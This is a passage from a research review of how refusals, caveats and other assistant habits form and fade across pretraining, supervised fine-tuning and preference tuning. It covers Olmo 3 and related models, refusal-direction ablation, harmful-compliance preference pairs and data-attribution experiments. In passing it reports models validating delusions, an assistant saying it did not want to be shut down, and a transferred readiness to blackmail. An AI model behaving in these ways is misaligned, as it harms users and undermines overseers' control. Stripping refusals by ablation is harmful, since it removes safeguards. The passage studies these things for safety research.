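| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | 85% | 4% | 13% | 68% | 27% |

Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction and that the base model's version transfers poorly. The numbers for Llama and Gemma look decisive, but the Llama result is less informative because removing the base model's own direction lowered that model's refusals of harmful requests only from 21% to 17%. A direction that has so little effect in its own model can't be expected to control refusals in another. Du and colleagues also took Llama's base and chat directions from different token positions, choosing whichever worked best in each model,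 which may account for some of the difference between the directions.

Gemma is the more convincing case. In the 2024 experiment, removing the direction had stopped Gemma's base model from refusing, and Du and colleagues took both of their Gemma directions from the same layer and position. The chat model still refused 87% of harmful requests without the base model's direction, so it must have acquired another way to refuse.

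Qwen doesn't fit the conclusion well. Du and colleagues count its transfer as unsuccessful too, but removing the base direction cut refusals from 85% to 13%. Adding it was much less effective. Of the three models, Qwen is the most likely to have seen instruction data during pretraining, so its base model may already have contained much of what the others gained only through fine-tuning.

Du and colleagues also took the refusal direction from the Allen Institute's version of Llama 3.1 8B, which was fine-tuned with SFT alone, and tested it in Meta's chat model. Removing the direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 36%, and adding it made the model refuse 98% of harmless requests. The two organisations had fine-tuned the same base model separately, yet their refusal directions were partly interchangeable, and neither closely resembled the one from the base model. Perhaps both fine-tuned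 models drew on something in the base model that the comparison of harmful and harmless requests missed, or they may have been trained on refusals with similar wording.

Fine-tuning changes some other directions less. Du and colleagues used the same method to find a truthfulness direction from true and false statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France". A classifier built from the base model's direction worked about as well on the chat model as one built from the chat model's own. For statements about cities, the accuracies were 95.9% and 94.7%. In the worst of six sets of Llama results, using the base direction lowered accuracy by 2.3 percentage points. Adding or subtracting the base direction also flipped the chat model's true-or-false answers about as reliably as the chat model's own direction did.

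However, this comparison demands somewhat more of refusals, because a truthfulness direction only has to record a judgement about a statement, while a refusal direction also has to lead to an action. A closer comparison would be between judging that a statement is false and judging that a request is harmful.

### Recognising harm and writing a refusal

Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, measured the recognition of harm separately from the push towards refusing. They used 18 pairs of base and chat models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each position by itself. Both add their output to a running total, from which the model finally predicts the next token.

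To test whether models recognize harmful requests, Weng and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell them from harmless ones, using only the output of one part of the model at a time. The classifiers already worked on the base models, especially on the output of early attention layers, and post-training brought no systematic improvement.

To measure the push towards refusal, they took the running total $h$ at various points and calculated which words the model would favour if it had to predict from there:

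$$E(h) = \log \sum_{i \in R} e^{z_i(h)} - \log \sum_{j \in C} e^{z_j(h)}.$$

$R$ is a set of tokens associated with refusing, $C$ is a set associated with complying, and $z_i(h)$ is the score that token $i$ would receive. At $E = 0$ the two sets are equally likely, and at $E = 2.3$ the refusal tokens are ten times as likely. The change in $E$ across one part of a layer measures how much that part pushes the model towards refusing. Weng and colleagues subtracted the average push for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones, so that a model that tends to refuse everything wouldn't score highly.

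In all 18 pairs, the MLPs pushed towards refusal words more strongly in the chat model than in the base model. The push also came later in the chat models, where the final quarter of the layers supplied 64% of its positive part, compared with 23% in the base models. Weng and colleagues also measured how strongly the same MLPs pushed towards matched sets of control words. The push towards refusal words was 1.1 times as strong as the push towards control words in base models and 4.2 times as strong in chat models.

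Some of this difference could come from the prompts, because only the chat models received a chat template. Without one, little in the prompt leads a base model to continue as an assistant. But when Weng and colleagues gave both models in each of six pairs the same input and measured at the same position, the push was still stronger after post-training.

These results help to reconcile the two earlier studies, whose measurements don't conflict. The 2024 researchers moved directions from chat models into base models, and Du and colleagues moved them the other way. Du and colleagues accept the earlier finding, but the two groups disagree about whether to describe fine-tuning as strengthening an old mechanism or building a different one.

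One plausible explanation is that the base model's direction mostly represents harm recognition, with a weak tendency to refuse, while the chat model's direction also includes the strong late push toward refusal. Adding the chat direction to a base model would then supply the missing push, and the base model can already word a refusal. Removing the base direction from a chat model would leave most of the push in place. Nobody has tested this explanation directly on the two studies' directions, and Qwen's results suggest that the balance between harm recognition and the push to refuse differs between models.

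Llama 3.1's base model already associated harmful requests with refusals, so post-training elicited its refusals. If the model had a 21% chance of refusing each harmful request, then by Li and Liu's formula, training could raise that to 98% with a reward advantage of only 5.2β. Refusal can be this easy to train even if most of the mechanism that later produces it is new.

### Features found only in chat models

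If post-training creates new mechanisms, some of their parts should be missing from the base model. Researchers look for these parts with a crosscoder, which learns one dictionary of features for the base and fine-tuned models and records how strongly each feature appears in each model. A feature might respond to jokes or to requests for a summary. A feature with zero strength in the base model looks like a product of fine-tuning.

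Many features that appeared to exist only in chat models turned out to be artefacts. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and found two errors in the usual method of training crosscoders. The method penalises weak features so heavily that it can set a feature's strength in the base model to zero even when the feature is present. It can also label a feature as new in the chat model when the base model represents it by a combination of other features. Most of the 3,176 features that appeared to be chat-only failed a check for these errors.

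A different training method largely avoided the problem. Several of the chat-only features it found concerned refusals. One responded to requests for harmful instructions. Another responded to a hostile remark about French people but not to a question about building a bomb. Other features responded when the user had left out necessary information or when a question reached the limits of the model's knowledge. These might contribute to caveats and to refusals where the model can't do what was asked, though Minder and colleagues didn't test that.

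About 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on the tokens that mark the boundary between speakers' turns. Little or nothing in a base model's training makes those tokens special, so fine-tuning could make a feature look new just by making an existing concept active on them. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a feature that fine-tuning created from an existing one that now responds to different text. They also examined only the middle layer of a small model, whereas Weng and colleagues found the strongest push towards refusal near the end of the network.

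### When refusal appears during training

Saved checkpoints should show when the tendency to refuse first forms. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compares a "proto-refusal" direction from the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model with the chat model's refusal direction. The measure is their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The cosine was 0.155, or an angle of about 81 degrees, while two random directions would typically have a cosine of about 0.012. In a stricter comparison that allowed for the uneven spread of the model's activations, 95% of random directions stayed below 0.070. The base model therefore had a weak precursor of the chat model's refusal direction, but the two directions had little in common.

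By contrast, the directions that separate moral from neutral text had a cosine of 0.869 with their fully trained version after only 1,000 training steps, and 0.999 by the end of pretraining. SFT rotated them by about 40 degrees, and later stages left them unchanged. In the finished Olmo 3 chat model, refusals depended mainly on a narrow signal of harm and used little of this broader moral content, although Llama 3.1's refusals used more of it. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that models acquire moral comprehension in pretraining and that post-training builds a largely new refusal mechanism.

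The evidence on timing is weaker than that conclusion suggests. Across 13 checkpoints, the proto-refusal direction settled into its final form, while its cosine similarity with the chat model's direction stayed between 0.139 and 0.155. But all 13 come from the last part of Olmo 3's base training, on long documents, after the model had trained on the assistant answers in its mid-training data. They therefore can't show when the proto-refusal direction first appeared or whether those answers helped create it.

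In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) tried 60 harmful requests on each released checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B. The base model refused few of them, and removing its candidate refusal direction made almost no difference. From supervised fine-tuning (SFT) onwards, the model refused nearly all of them, and removing the direction reduced refusals. This is decent evidence that SFT introduced the behaviour in this model, but weaker evidence that no refusal direction existed before. Removing a direction can't reduce refusals much in a model that hardly refuses, so adding it would have been a fairer test.

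OLMo 2 1B refused little before fine-tuning, while Qwen 1.5's base model, which has half as many parameters, did refuse. Size alone therefore doesn't explain OLMo's low refusal rate. A difference in pretraining data seems a more likely reason.

Developers can also put refusals in the pretraining data deliberately. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) describes turning the most harmful pretraining examples into requests paired with refusals. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) added safety data between pretraining and post-training, which made the base models safer before any fine-tuning. Much of the benefit remained after SFT on general data with no safety prompts. Refusals by base models built this way come from their developers' choices about data, just as a chat model's do.

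## How refusals rise in fine-tuning and fall in preference tuning

Later training can undo some of the caution a model learned earlier. In Olmo 3 7B, safety-related values rose during SFT and fell during DPO, and Sun and colleagues found that most of the change during DPO came from the model refusing less.

They tested the model after each stage on 43,960 questions, each of which sets two of 265 values against each other. The test includes 14 sample answers per question, seven for each value, which range from strongly opposing the value to strongly favouring it. A judge model compares the model's answer with these samples, and the value that the answer favours more wins the contest. The Bradley-Terry model, a common way to rank sports teams, turns the wins into a score $s$ for each value:

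$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}}.$$

A value that scores one point higher than another should win about 73% of the contests between them. The scores are relative, so a value's score can fall just because other scores have risen.

The base model ranked safety low, which fits its frequent compliance with harmful requests. It then had two rounds of SFT, first on worked reasoning and then on ordinary assistant answers. Both made it safer, but the second, whose data included examples specifically about safety, changed its values more. Values such as trauma responsiveness rose in the ranking. DPO then moved the ranking back towards values the researchers classed as non-safe, such as luxury and sexual freedom.

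Reinforcement learning, the last stage, changed the ranking very little. The researchers suggest this is because it rewarded only answers a program could check. That can't be the whole explanation, since Ettinger and colleagues also describe training on general chat at this stage.

### Separating values from refusals

For some values, the most favourable sample answer in the test was usually a refusal. Declining to reproduce a text, for example, could show great respect for intellectual property, so a model that refuses often would score highly on this value regardless of how it treats copyright.

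The researchers gave each value a refusal score, the share of refusals among the sample answers that most favoured it. They compared these scores with the value rankings of 12 leading commercial models. Claude models tended to rank values with high refusal scores near the top, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 ranked them near the bottom. Much of the apparent difference in values could therefore have been a difference in how readily the models refused.

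The researchers then generated a new set of questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet didn't refuse, and included no refusals among the sample answers. Changes in a model's values still correlated with the earlier refusal scores, though less strongly. Since the new questions gave models little to refuse, a tendency to refuse seems to go with a general caution that also affects ordinary answers. This fits Marks and colleagues' idea of a cautious character, but the same training examples could also teach both habits.

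### What a model learns from one preference pair

Suppose a user asks for a rude limerick about their landlord. In the training pair, the preferred answer $a$ is a limerick, and the rejected answer $b$ is "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." DPO compares the current model's probabilities, $p$, with those of the SFT model it started from, $p_0$:

$$m = \log \frac{p(a)}{p_0(a)} - \log \frac{p(b)}{p_0(b)}, \qquad \text{loss} = -\log \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta m}}.$$

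The margin $m$ measures how far training has shifted the model towards the limerick and away from the refusal. At the start the two models are identical, so $m$ is 0 and the loss is 0.69. Each training step is meant to make the limerick more likely and the refusal less likely. If the limerick becomes 1.5 times as likely as before and the refusal a fifth as likely, $m$ is about 2. With $\beta = 1$, the loss is then 0.13, and the push from this pair is about a quarter of what it was.

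The formula contains no term for harm, so the push against the refusal would be the same whether the limerick won because it was funny, because it rhymed or because the rejected answer was so short. The pair also doesn't show that rude limericks are acceptable but bomb instructions are not. The model has to infer those limits from the other pairs and from earlier training.

Refusals are also unusually repetitive. In two pairs from Olmo 3's preference data, printed in *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026), the preferred answers are different crude comic stories, while the rejected answers are "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that request" and "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." Over thousands of such pairs, training pushes up the probability of many different words in the preferred answers but repeatedly pushes down the same few words that open refusals.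 This probably also makes refusals rarer on requests very different from those in the pairs.

It is less certain what replaces the refusal. The loss depends only on the margin, so it can shrink even if both answers become less likely, as long as the refusal's likelihood falls by a larger factor. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) lists this drop in the likelihood of preferred answers as a known weakness of DPO. If the limerick became half as likely and the refusal a tenth as likely, $m$ would still be 1.6. The lost probability would go to answers outside the pair, perhaps a milder limerick or one that opens with a disclaimer.

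*LLM Post-Training* (2025) points out that DPO also treats an answer as a single unit. If the preferred answer is a limerick followed by "please don't send this to him", the model learns to favour both, even if whoever chose the answer disliked the caveat.

### How refusals end up as the rejected answers

Refusals can end up as the rejected answers in preference data even if nobody decides that they are bad. For OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, the developers collected answers from a pool of 20 models and had GPT-4o grade them. The best-graded answer became the preferred one, and one of the rest, chosen at random, became the rejected one. A refusal will get a low grade under any scheme that gives enough weight to doing what the user asked.

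Many of Olmo 3's pairs come from a method called delta learning, which can work without a grader. *From research to practice*, a set of RLHF Book lecture slides, gives an example in which the preferred answers come from a 3-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from a model half that size. The method assumes that the larger model usually answers better. If the smaller model also refuses more often, training against its answers will teach the new model to refuse less, even though no one compared how well the two models judge safety.

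Preference pairs chosen for safety can also make a model less safe. In the values study, researchers trained Olmo 3's SFT model on an older collection of pairs meant to teach harmlessness. The preferred answers were safer than the rejected ones, but they were still much more harmful than what the model would have written by itself, so learning to imitate them made it less safe.

### Tracing a lost refusal to its training pairs

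After DPO, OLMo 2 7B complied with some harmful requests if they came with an instruction about the form of the answer, such as a word limit. It still refused those requests without the instruction, and before DPO it refused them either way. In one example, adding a word limit raised its compliance from 0% to 95%. Goodfire traced the loss of refusals to particular preference pairs.

To find the pairs responsible, the researchers first looked for prompts that showed the change clearly. Of 8,000 generated requests, 150 drew a harmful answer only from the DPO model, and only when the instruction about form was present. They fed both the old refusal and the new harmful answer to the SFT model, and averaged its activations over each. Subtracting one average from the other gives a vector that describes how the behaviour changed. They averaged these vectors over the 150 prompts, then computed a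 similar vector for every preference pair and compared the two:

$$v = \frac{1}{150} \sum_{x} \left[\bar{h}(x, y_{\text{DPO}}) - \bar{h}(x, y_{\text{SFT}})\right], \qquad d_i = \bar{h}(x_i, a_i) - \bar{h}(x_i, b_i), \qquad \text{score}_i = \frac{v \cdot d_i}{\lVert v \rVert \, \lVert d_i \rVert}.$$

Here $\bar{h}(x, y)$ is the SFT model's average activation on answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the preferred and rejected answers in pair $i$. The score is the cosine between the two vectors. It is close to 1 if preferring $a_i$ to $b_i$ pushes the model in the same direction as the observed change, and close to −1 if it pushes the opposite way.

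As a check, the researchers added $v$ to the SFT model's activations. The model began to comply with harmful requests, but again only when they included an instruction about form, so the vector captured this behaviour and not a general willingness to do harm. The highest-scoring pairs had harmful prompts, often with detailed instructions on tone and format, and the preferred answer complied while the rejected one refused. A model could easily learn from these pairs to treat detailed instructions as a sign that it should comply.

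The researchers then changed the data and repeated DPO from the SFT checkpoint. Removing the 30,000 highest-scoring of 378,000 pairs produced the 63% reduction mentioned earlier. Keeping the pairs but swapping which answer counted as preferred cut the harmful behaviour by 78%. Both changes slightly increased over-refusal, and swapping also slightly reduced accuracy on school maths problems.

Goodfire takes the larger reduction from swapping pairs, compared with removing them, as a sign that many were mislabeled. Some plainly were, but the difference is weak evidence that many were. Removing a pair only stops it from pushing the model towards compliance, while swapping it also pushes the model towards refusal, so swapping should have a stronger effect even if the original labels were reasonable.

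The largest reduction, 84%, came from dropping every pair with an answer from any of four models in the pool. Each ranking method the researchers tried gave a different set of four, so the result doesn't show that four particular models were to blame.

### Why a top-ranked example isn't an explanation

Even if a behaviour had nothing to do with the preference data, some pair would still rank highest, and researchers could probably find a plausible explanation for it. Goodfire addressed this part of the problem by retraining without the top-ranked pairs and finding that the behaviour became less common.

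It is harder to explain why those pairs outweighed others in the same data that trained the model to do the opposite. Goodfire's scores ranged from −0.63 to 0.59. In the lowest-scoring pairs, the preferred answer refused and the rejected one complied. In one of them, the preferred answer over-refused by declining to write a sarcastic critique of a children's TV show. A reader who saw only these pairs might have predicted that DPO would make the model more cautious.

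The same difficulty arose in the values study with Olmo 3, which had started to validate users' delusions after DPO. In the top-ranked pair for this behaviour, the chosen response was an answer and the rejected one was a refusal, while in the bottom-ranked pair the reverse was true. The ranking can't show whether the test prompt resembled the top-ranked pair more closely or the model had learned a general rule to be helpful and not refuse.

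An experiment in the same study suggests that ease of learning does not explain the shift toward compliance. The researchers trained the SFT model on about 16,000 of the preference pairs, then trained it again from the same starting point with the labels flipped. The flipped pairs changed the model more and made it more inclined to refuse. Reinforcing the caution the model had just learned in SFT seems to be easier than reversing it.

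That makes it more likely that the full dataset's effect came from the large number of pairs. If so, researchers should be able to predict the change from the average pair, without knowing in advance which behaviour to look for.

### Predicting the change before training

Sun and colleagues tried this for the whole list of values. They took the difference in activations between the preferred and rejected answers, averaged it over the dataset, and measured how far it pointed in the direction of each value. They used this to rank the values by how much they would rise or fall, without training the model. The ranking's correlation with the actual changes was 0.741, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. A sample of 1% of the data gave similar predictions, so they can't have depended on a handful of extreme pairs.

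The success is less impressive than the number of values makes it sound. Most of the change was a fall in refusals, so a method that detected only the preference against refusals could get much of the ranking right. Sun and colleagues think this is probably what theirs did. Detecting that preference is still useful for predicting what will happen to refusals.

Bhalla and colleagues made more detailed predictions from 259,842 of Olmo 3's preference pairs. They used a sparse autoencoder, which learns a dictionary of features as a crosscoder does, but for one model. They then grouped features that tend to appear together into 814 clusters. For each pair and each cluster $T$, they calculated

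$$u = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{g \in T} \left( \mathbf{1}[c_g > 0.01] - \mathbf{1}[r_g > 0.01] \right),$$

where $c_g$ is the share of tokens in the preferred answer on which feature $g$ is active, and $r_g$ is the same for the rejected answer. Each bracket $\mathbf{1}[\,\cdot\,]$ is 1 if the condition inside holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose a cluster contains four features related to refusing, three of which appear only in the rejected answer and one in both. Then $u$ is −3/4, and the pair teaches the model to use this cluster less.

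Preferred answers are often longer, so they contain more of almost everything. To correct for this, Bhalla and colleagues sorted the pairs into 512 groups by subject and compared each group's average with that of all the others. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B on Olmo 3's SFT data and preference pairs, and compared its answers before and after DPO. Their predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in how much the feature clusters changed. For changes on particular kinds of prompt, the figure was 58%, partly because many kinds made up only about 0.1% of the data.

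The prompts for this test came from the preference data, so it mostly shows that DPO changed the model's responses to its training prompts in the way the pairs implied. Separate safety tests provide more useful evidence. Because the analysis had found many pairs that taught compliance with unsafe requests, Bhalla and colleagues tried removing some of them. They scored every answer by how strongly it activated the SFT model's refusal direction, and removed the 5% of pairs in which the rejected answer outscored the preferred one by the most.

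| Model | Harmful answers: SFT | After DPO | After DPO without the 5% | Harmless requests answered: SFT | After DPO | After DPO without the 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% | 21.7% | 15.6% | 88.8% | 98.8% | 96.0% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 12.0% | 13.2% | 5.8% | 89.6% | 98.0% | 93.2% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 9.0% | 14.3% | 5.1% | 90.0% | 100.0% | 97.6% |
| Tulu 3 70B | 7.4% | 19.7% | 5.0% | 88.4% | 97.6% | 94.0% |

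The first three models were trained on Olmo 3's preference pairs, and the last on an older set. In all four, DPO increased harmful answers and nearly eliminated refusals of harmless requests. A developer who measured only over-refusal would have seen an improvement and missed the increase in harmful answers. DPO seems to have made the models less likely to refuse in general, as one would expect if they had mainly learned to avoid a few stock phrases.

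Removing the 5% brought harmful answers down to the SFT level or below, while the models still answered more harmless requests than they had before DPO. Three of the four models ended up clearly safer than the SFT model, so training on the remaining pairs must have added some caution, which the pairs favouring compliance had outweighed in the full dataset. This test explains why compliance increased better than any list of top-ranked examples does, although a run with a random 5% removed would have made the comparison cleaner.

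Bhalla and colleagues also kept all the pairs and changed the loss instead. With $s$ for an answer's refusal score, they used

$$\text{loss} = -\log \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta m + \lambda [s(a) - s(b)])}},$$

and made $\lambda$ negative. In the limerick pair, the preferred answer has the lower refusal score, so the added term is positive, and the loss is already small before the model has learned anything from the pair. If the term is 3, the initial push is only a tenth of its usual strength. In a pair that prefers the refusal, the term would be −3, which nearly doubles the push.

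With this change, the four models gave harmful answers only 0.3% to 4.0% of the time, but three of them answered only 80% to 86% of harmless requests, fewer than before DPO. Changing the setting can therefore lead to over-refusal instead of a loss of refusals, even with the same data.

### Disclaimers, hedges and links

A model that stops refusing may start adding disclaimers instead. In one example from Bhalla and colleagues, the SFT model declined an unsafe request, while the DPO model complied but added disclaimers. One example is little evidence of how often this happens, and a safety score that counts only harmful answers would not show it. Still, a fall in refusals doesn't necessarily mean a fall in every kind of caution.

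The same paper shows that a small amount of data can teach a model to hedge. Bhalla and colleagues rewrote about 5% of the SFT answers and replaced about 5% of the preference pairs to display a chosen trait, such as excessive hedging. When prompted to start a story, the model trained to hedge produced a "tentative, arguably initial draft" and qualified almost everything about it. Another version, trained to be overconfident, described polar bears as "without question the most perfectly adapted mammals" for the Arctic cold.

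They also had to change the SFT data, because the traits were otherwise too rare for DPO to strengthen at its normal settings. More aggressive settings could have forced a trait in, but would have weakened the model's other abilities. This follows from Li and Liu's argument that preference tuning works best on habits the model already shows occasionally. Refusals in Olmo 3 seem to have followed a similar pattern, with SFT making them common and DPO adjusting how often they appeared.

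DPO also strengthened the habit of sending readers to outside resources, which can look like caution. On 100 questions about sensitive topics, Llama 3.1 8B produced 37 broken links after SFT and 412 after DPO. The preference data included examples where an answer full of official-looking links was preferred over one that described the same kinds of resources in general terms.

Removing all 9,732 pairs whose preferred answers contained links reduced the number of broken links only to 354. The model may have learned to produce them from a broader preference for answers that look detailed and well sourced. Removing examples that visibly show the behavior worked far less well for links than for refusals, and Rosser and Lee found that removing SFT examples often has just as little effect.

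## Removing the suspect examples from OLMo's fine-tuning data

Rosser and Lee tried to remove seven habits from Olmo 3 7B by deleting the SFT examples that display them and training again. This worked reliably only for refusals, though they had expected it to work for most of a chat model's habits.

The full SFT stage uses about 2.27 million examples, so repeating it for every test would have taken too much compute. Each test instead started from the model after mid-training and trained it on a 1% sample, about 25,000 examples, with the original mix of maths, code, chat and other categories. The data came from the "thinking" version of Olmo 3, which reasons at length before it answers.

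They also trained a small adapter instead of the whole model. The method, called LoRA, leaves each of the model's weight matrices $W$ fixed and learns a correction to it:

$$W' = W + BA.$$

$B$ has 64 columns and $A$ has 64 rows, so if $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096, training adjusts about 524,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

The resulting model was a passable imitation of the published chat model. It separated its reasoning cleanly from its answer in 97.6% of responses, up from 35.2% before training. But a judge model rated only 49% of its responses as usable assistant answers, half the rate for the published chat model.

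The seven habits were using bold text, presenting both sides, citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism, leaning liberal, favouring the Chinese government's positions, telling upset users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests while steering the user towards something else. Presenting both sides, with phrases like "on the one hand", is the closest of these to a caveat. None of the habits is a disclaimer, a warning or a hedge about facts, so the results apply to those only by analogy. For each habit, the model answered 100 questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the answers against a rubric.

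### How to score a training example

To choose which examples to delete, Rosser and Lee scored all 25,000 for each habit in several ways. The most principled was the influence function. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, derive it by imagining that training gives one example $z$ a little extra weight $\varepsilon$:

$$\theta(\varepsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \left[ \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} L(z_j, \theta) + \varepsilon L(z, \theta) \right], \qquad \left. \frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} \right|_{\varepsilon=0} = -H^{-1} \nabla_\theta L(z, \theta).$$

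The first formula defines the parameters $\theta$ that training would reach with the extra weight. The second gives the rate at which they change as that weight increases from zero. Multiplying this rate by the gradient of the error on an output $z'$ gives the rate of change in that error, and reversing the sign gives the influence score $I(z, z')$ from the introduction. Deleting an example amounts to setting $\varepsilon$ to $-1/N$.

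A model with one parameter shows when the estimate is inaccurate. Suppose the parameter is trained to match ten numbers, five 0s and five 10s, by minimizing half the squared difference. It settles on their average, 5. The influence function predicts that deleting one of the 10s would lower the parameter to 4.5, and the true answer is 4.44. For deleting all five 10s, adding up the individual predictions gives 2.5, but the true answer is 0. The estimate is good for small changes to the data and poor for large ones, and Rosser and Lee removed up to a quarter of their data.

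In a language model with billions of parameters, $H$ would have billions of rows and columns. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, made the calculation feasible for models of up to 52 billion parameters with an approximation called EK-FAC, which describes the curvature of each layer separately with much smaller matrices. Grosse and colleagues warn that influence functions in neural networks match the effect of real retraining poorly, and are better at describing small adjustments around the trained model.

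Influential text also doesn't have to resemble the behaviour it influences. Grosse and colleagues looked for the training passages that most influenced an AI assistant's statement that it didn't want to be shut down. In a small model, the top passages only shared words with the statement, such as "continue" and "existing". In the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage was a scene from a novel in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, pleads with the crew to stay. Across their queries, the influence was spread over many passages, which suggests that deleting a few examples may have little effect.

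A probe is a cheaper method. Rosser and Lee had the larger Olmo 3 32B write answers that showed a habit strongly and answers that showed the opposite, then trained a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart from a model's activations. The classifier learns a direction $w$, and the score of a training example $x$ is

$$s(x) = \frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert} \cdot \left( \bar{h}(x) - \mu \right),$$

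where $\bar{h}(x)$ is the average activation on the example and $\mu$ is the average over all the training examples. A high score means that the example resembles the habit more than most of the data does. It doesn't mean that the model learned the habit from that example.

The simplest method was an LLM judge. Gemini 3 Flash read each example and scored it from −5 to 5 for how much it might encourage the habit. Its instructions were to ignore the topic and look for indirect signs, such as excessive qualifiers or uncritical acceptance of what the user had said. Other methods were variants of Goodfire's activation-difference method.

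### A test with planted examples

The mixture of risky financial advice and ordinary conversations, described in the introduction, served as a check on these methods. The activation-difference method and the probe did better than EK-FAC but not as well as the judge:

| Method used to choose 6,000 examples | Risky examples left in the data | Harmful answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 2,981 | 13.94% |
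| EK-FAC | 1,751 | 12.15% |
| Activation differences | 1,942 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 1,417 | 2.65% |
| LLM judge | 163 | 0.00% |

With 800 answers per model, the gap between EK-FAC and random removal could easily be due to chance. The activation-difference method left more of the risky examples in the data than EK-FAC did, yet it halved the harm. Either EK-FAC left in the most damaging examples, which it is meant to remove, or results vary more from one training run to the next than the table indicates.

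The check shows that the judge and the probe can find the source of a behaviour when one exists. But this was an easy case, because half the data was bad and all the bad data came from one narrow collection. A habit of the real Olmo 3 might instead come from a few dozen examples, or from a slight tendency in most of the fine-tuning data.

### What deletion changed

For each habit and method, Rosser and Lee removed the highest-scoring 10% of the examples, retrained the adapter from the same starting point and asked the questions again. They repeated this with the top 25%. As a control, they removed the same number of examples at random. For habits other than refusal, targeted removal was generally no better than random removal.

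The clearest failure involved the phrase "your feelings are valid". Only about 0.2% of the examples, or roughly 50, contained "valid" along with a word like "feeling" or "concern". Removing the top 10%, about 2,500 examples, did not make the model less likely to tell users that their feelings were valid. This is a good test only if the scoring methods ranked most of those 50 in the top 10%. The judge may have missed some because its instructions emphasised indirect signs, and searching the text for the phrase would have been a better test. Still, it would be odd if all the methods had missed them.

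In one case, after Rosser and Lee deleted the examples that the probe had flagged for ethical frameworks, the model did cite such frameworks much less. But it also scored like the mid-trained model on every other habit, so this training run had failed to turn it into an assistant. Similarly, a model that adds fewer caveats after filtering may just be worse at answering, and only a check on unrelated habits would reveal this.

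For both-sides framing, they also removed increasing amounts of data, choosing examples either with the judge or at random. The habit declined at the same pace either way, so it seems to depend on how much assistant data the model sees and hardly at all on which examples it sees.

Removing the examples flagged by the probe or the judge did reduce refusals. The composition of the data probably explains much of this. Ettinger and colleagues list 89,642 examples in the full SFT data that came from three collections of safety prompts, about 4% of the total. A 1% sample would therefore contain about 1,000 of them, few enough that a 10% cut could remove them all. They are also easy to recognise, since most involve a harmful request, a refusal or both, whereas both-sides framing can appear in an answer about almost anything.

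### Training on code alone

If SFT teaches a habit through examples that display it, a model trained without such examples shouldn't acquire it. Rosser and Lee trained the adapter on coding problems only, and in another run on reasoning and science problems only. Both-sides framing and the liberal lean came back anyway. Bold text and validation of feelings also increased, but less than with the full mixture. Refusals didn't increase.

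They then took the quarter of the full sample that the judge or the probe had ranked highest for refusal and added it to the coding data. Refusals returned and rose above their level in the model trained without the top 10%. Together with the deletion result, this is good evidence that SFT examples cause this model's refusals. It doesn't show that the ranking was precise, because a random quarter of the sample would also contain about 250 safety examples, which might be enough to bring some refusals back.

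The coding result makes it unlikely that both-sides framing came from examples that visibly use it. A solution to a sorting problem gives the model no practice in weighing two sides of an argument, but it shares other features with a political answer, such as a patient tone, an orderly structure and a helpful speaker.

### Spread through the data or already in the model

Rosser and Lee offer two explanations. One is that SFT does teach these habits, but through faint traces spread across nearly all the data, so no filter can find them. The other is that the mid-trained model already contains one or more assistant characters with these habits, and almost any assistant data brings them out.

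The idea of an existing character is close to the account by Marks and colleagues, and *The Assistant Axis* (2026) suggests a possible mechanism. It links the default assistant character to a single direction in a model's activations, which seems to encode traits of the character types the assistant draws on. Certain prompts, and even some kinds of ordinary conversation, can push a model away from the assistant end of this direction. If several habits depend on the model's position along it, coding examples could strengthen all of them at once by moving the model towards the assistant end.

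This would also explain why deletion fails. Suppose each of the 25,000 examples moves the model slightly towards the assistant, and 5,000 would be enough to make it present both sides. Removing any 6,250 would then change almost nothing. The same would be true under the faint-traces explanation if there were enough traces, so deletion can't distinguish between the two explanations.

The traces might come from the models that wrote the answers. According to Ettinger and colleagues, QwQ-32B wrote most of the answers to coding problems, and DeepSeek R1 wrote those for ordinary chat and safety prompts. Both are reasoning models already trained as assistants. An answer about code could carry some of QwQ-32B's general habits, including ones that are obvious only in other conversations.

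Google DeepMind's *why do naive sft filters for safety properties fail* found that habits pass from the model that writes the answers to the model trained on them. It trained Gemini 3 Flash on the same 10,000 Olmo prompts with answers from different models. Answers by Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on two odd habits, disbelief that the year was 2026 and a readiness to blackmail in a contrived scenario, while the original Olmo answers didn't. Subliminal learning, a well-known form of hidden transfer, is an unlikely cause because it normally requires both models to share a starting point, and the two Gemini models had started from different random weights.

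The same study offers only mild support for the idea of a single character. Disbelief about the date rose smoothly with the share of Gemini answers, as it might if each answer moved the model slightly closer to Gemini's character. But a third habit, expressing distress after repeated criticism, depended much less on which model had written the answers. If the model had learned all three habits by taking on one Gemini character, they should have risen and fallen together.

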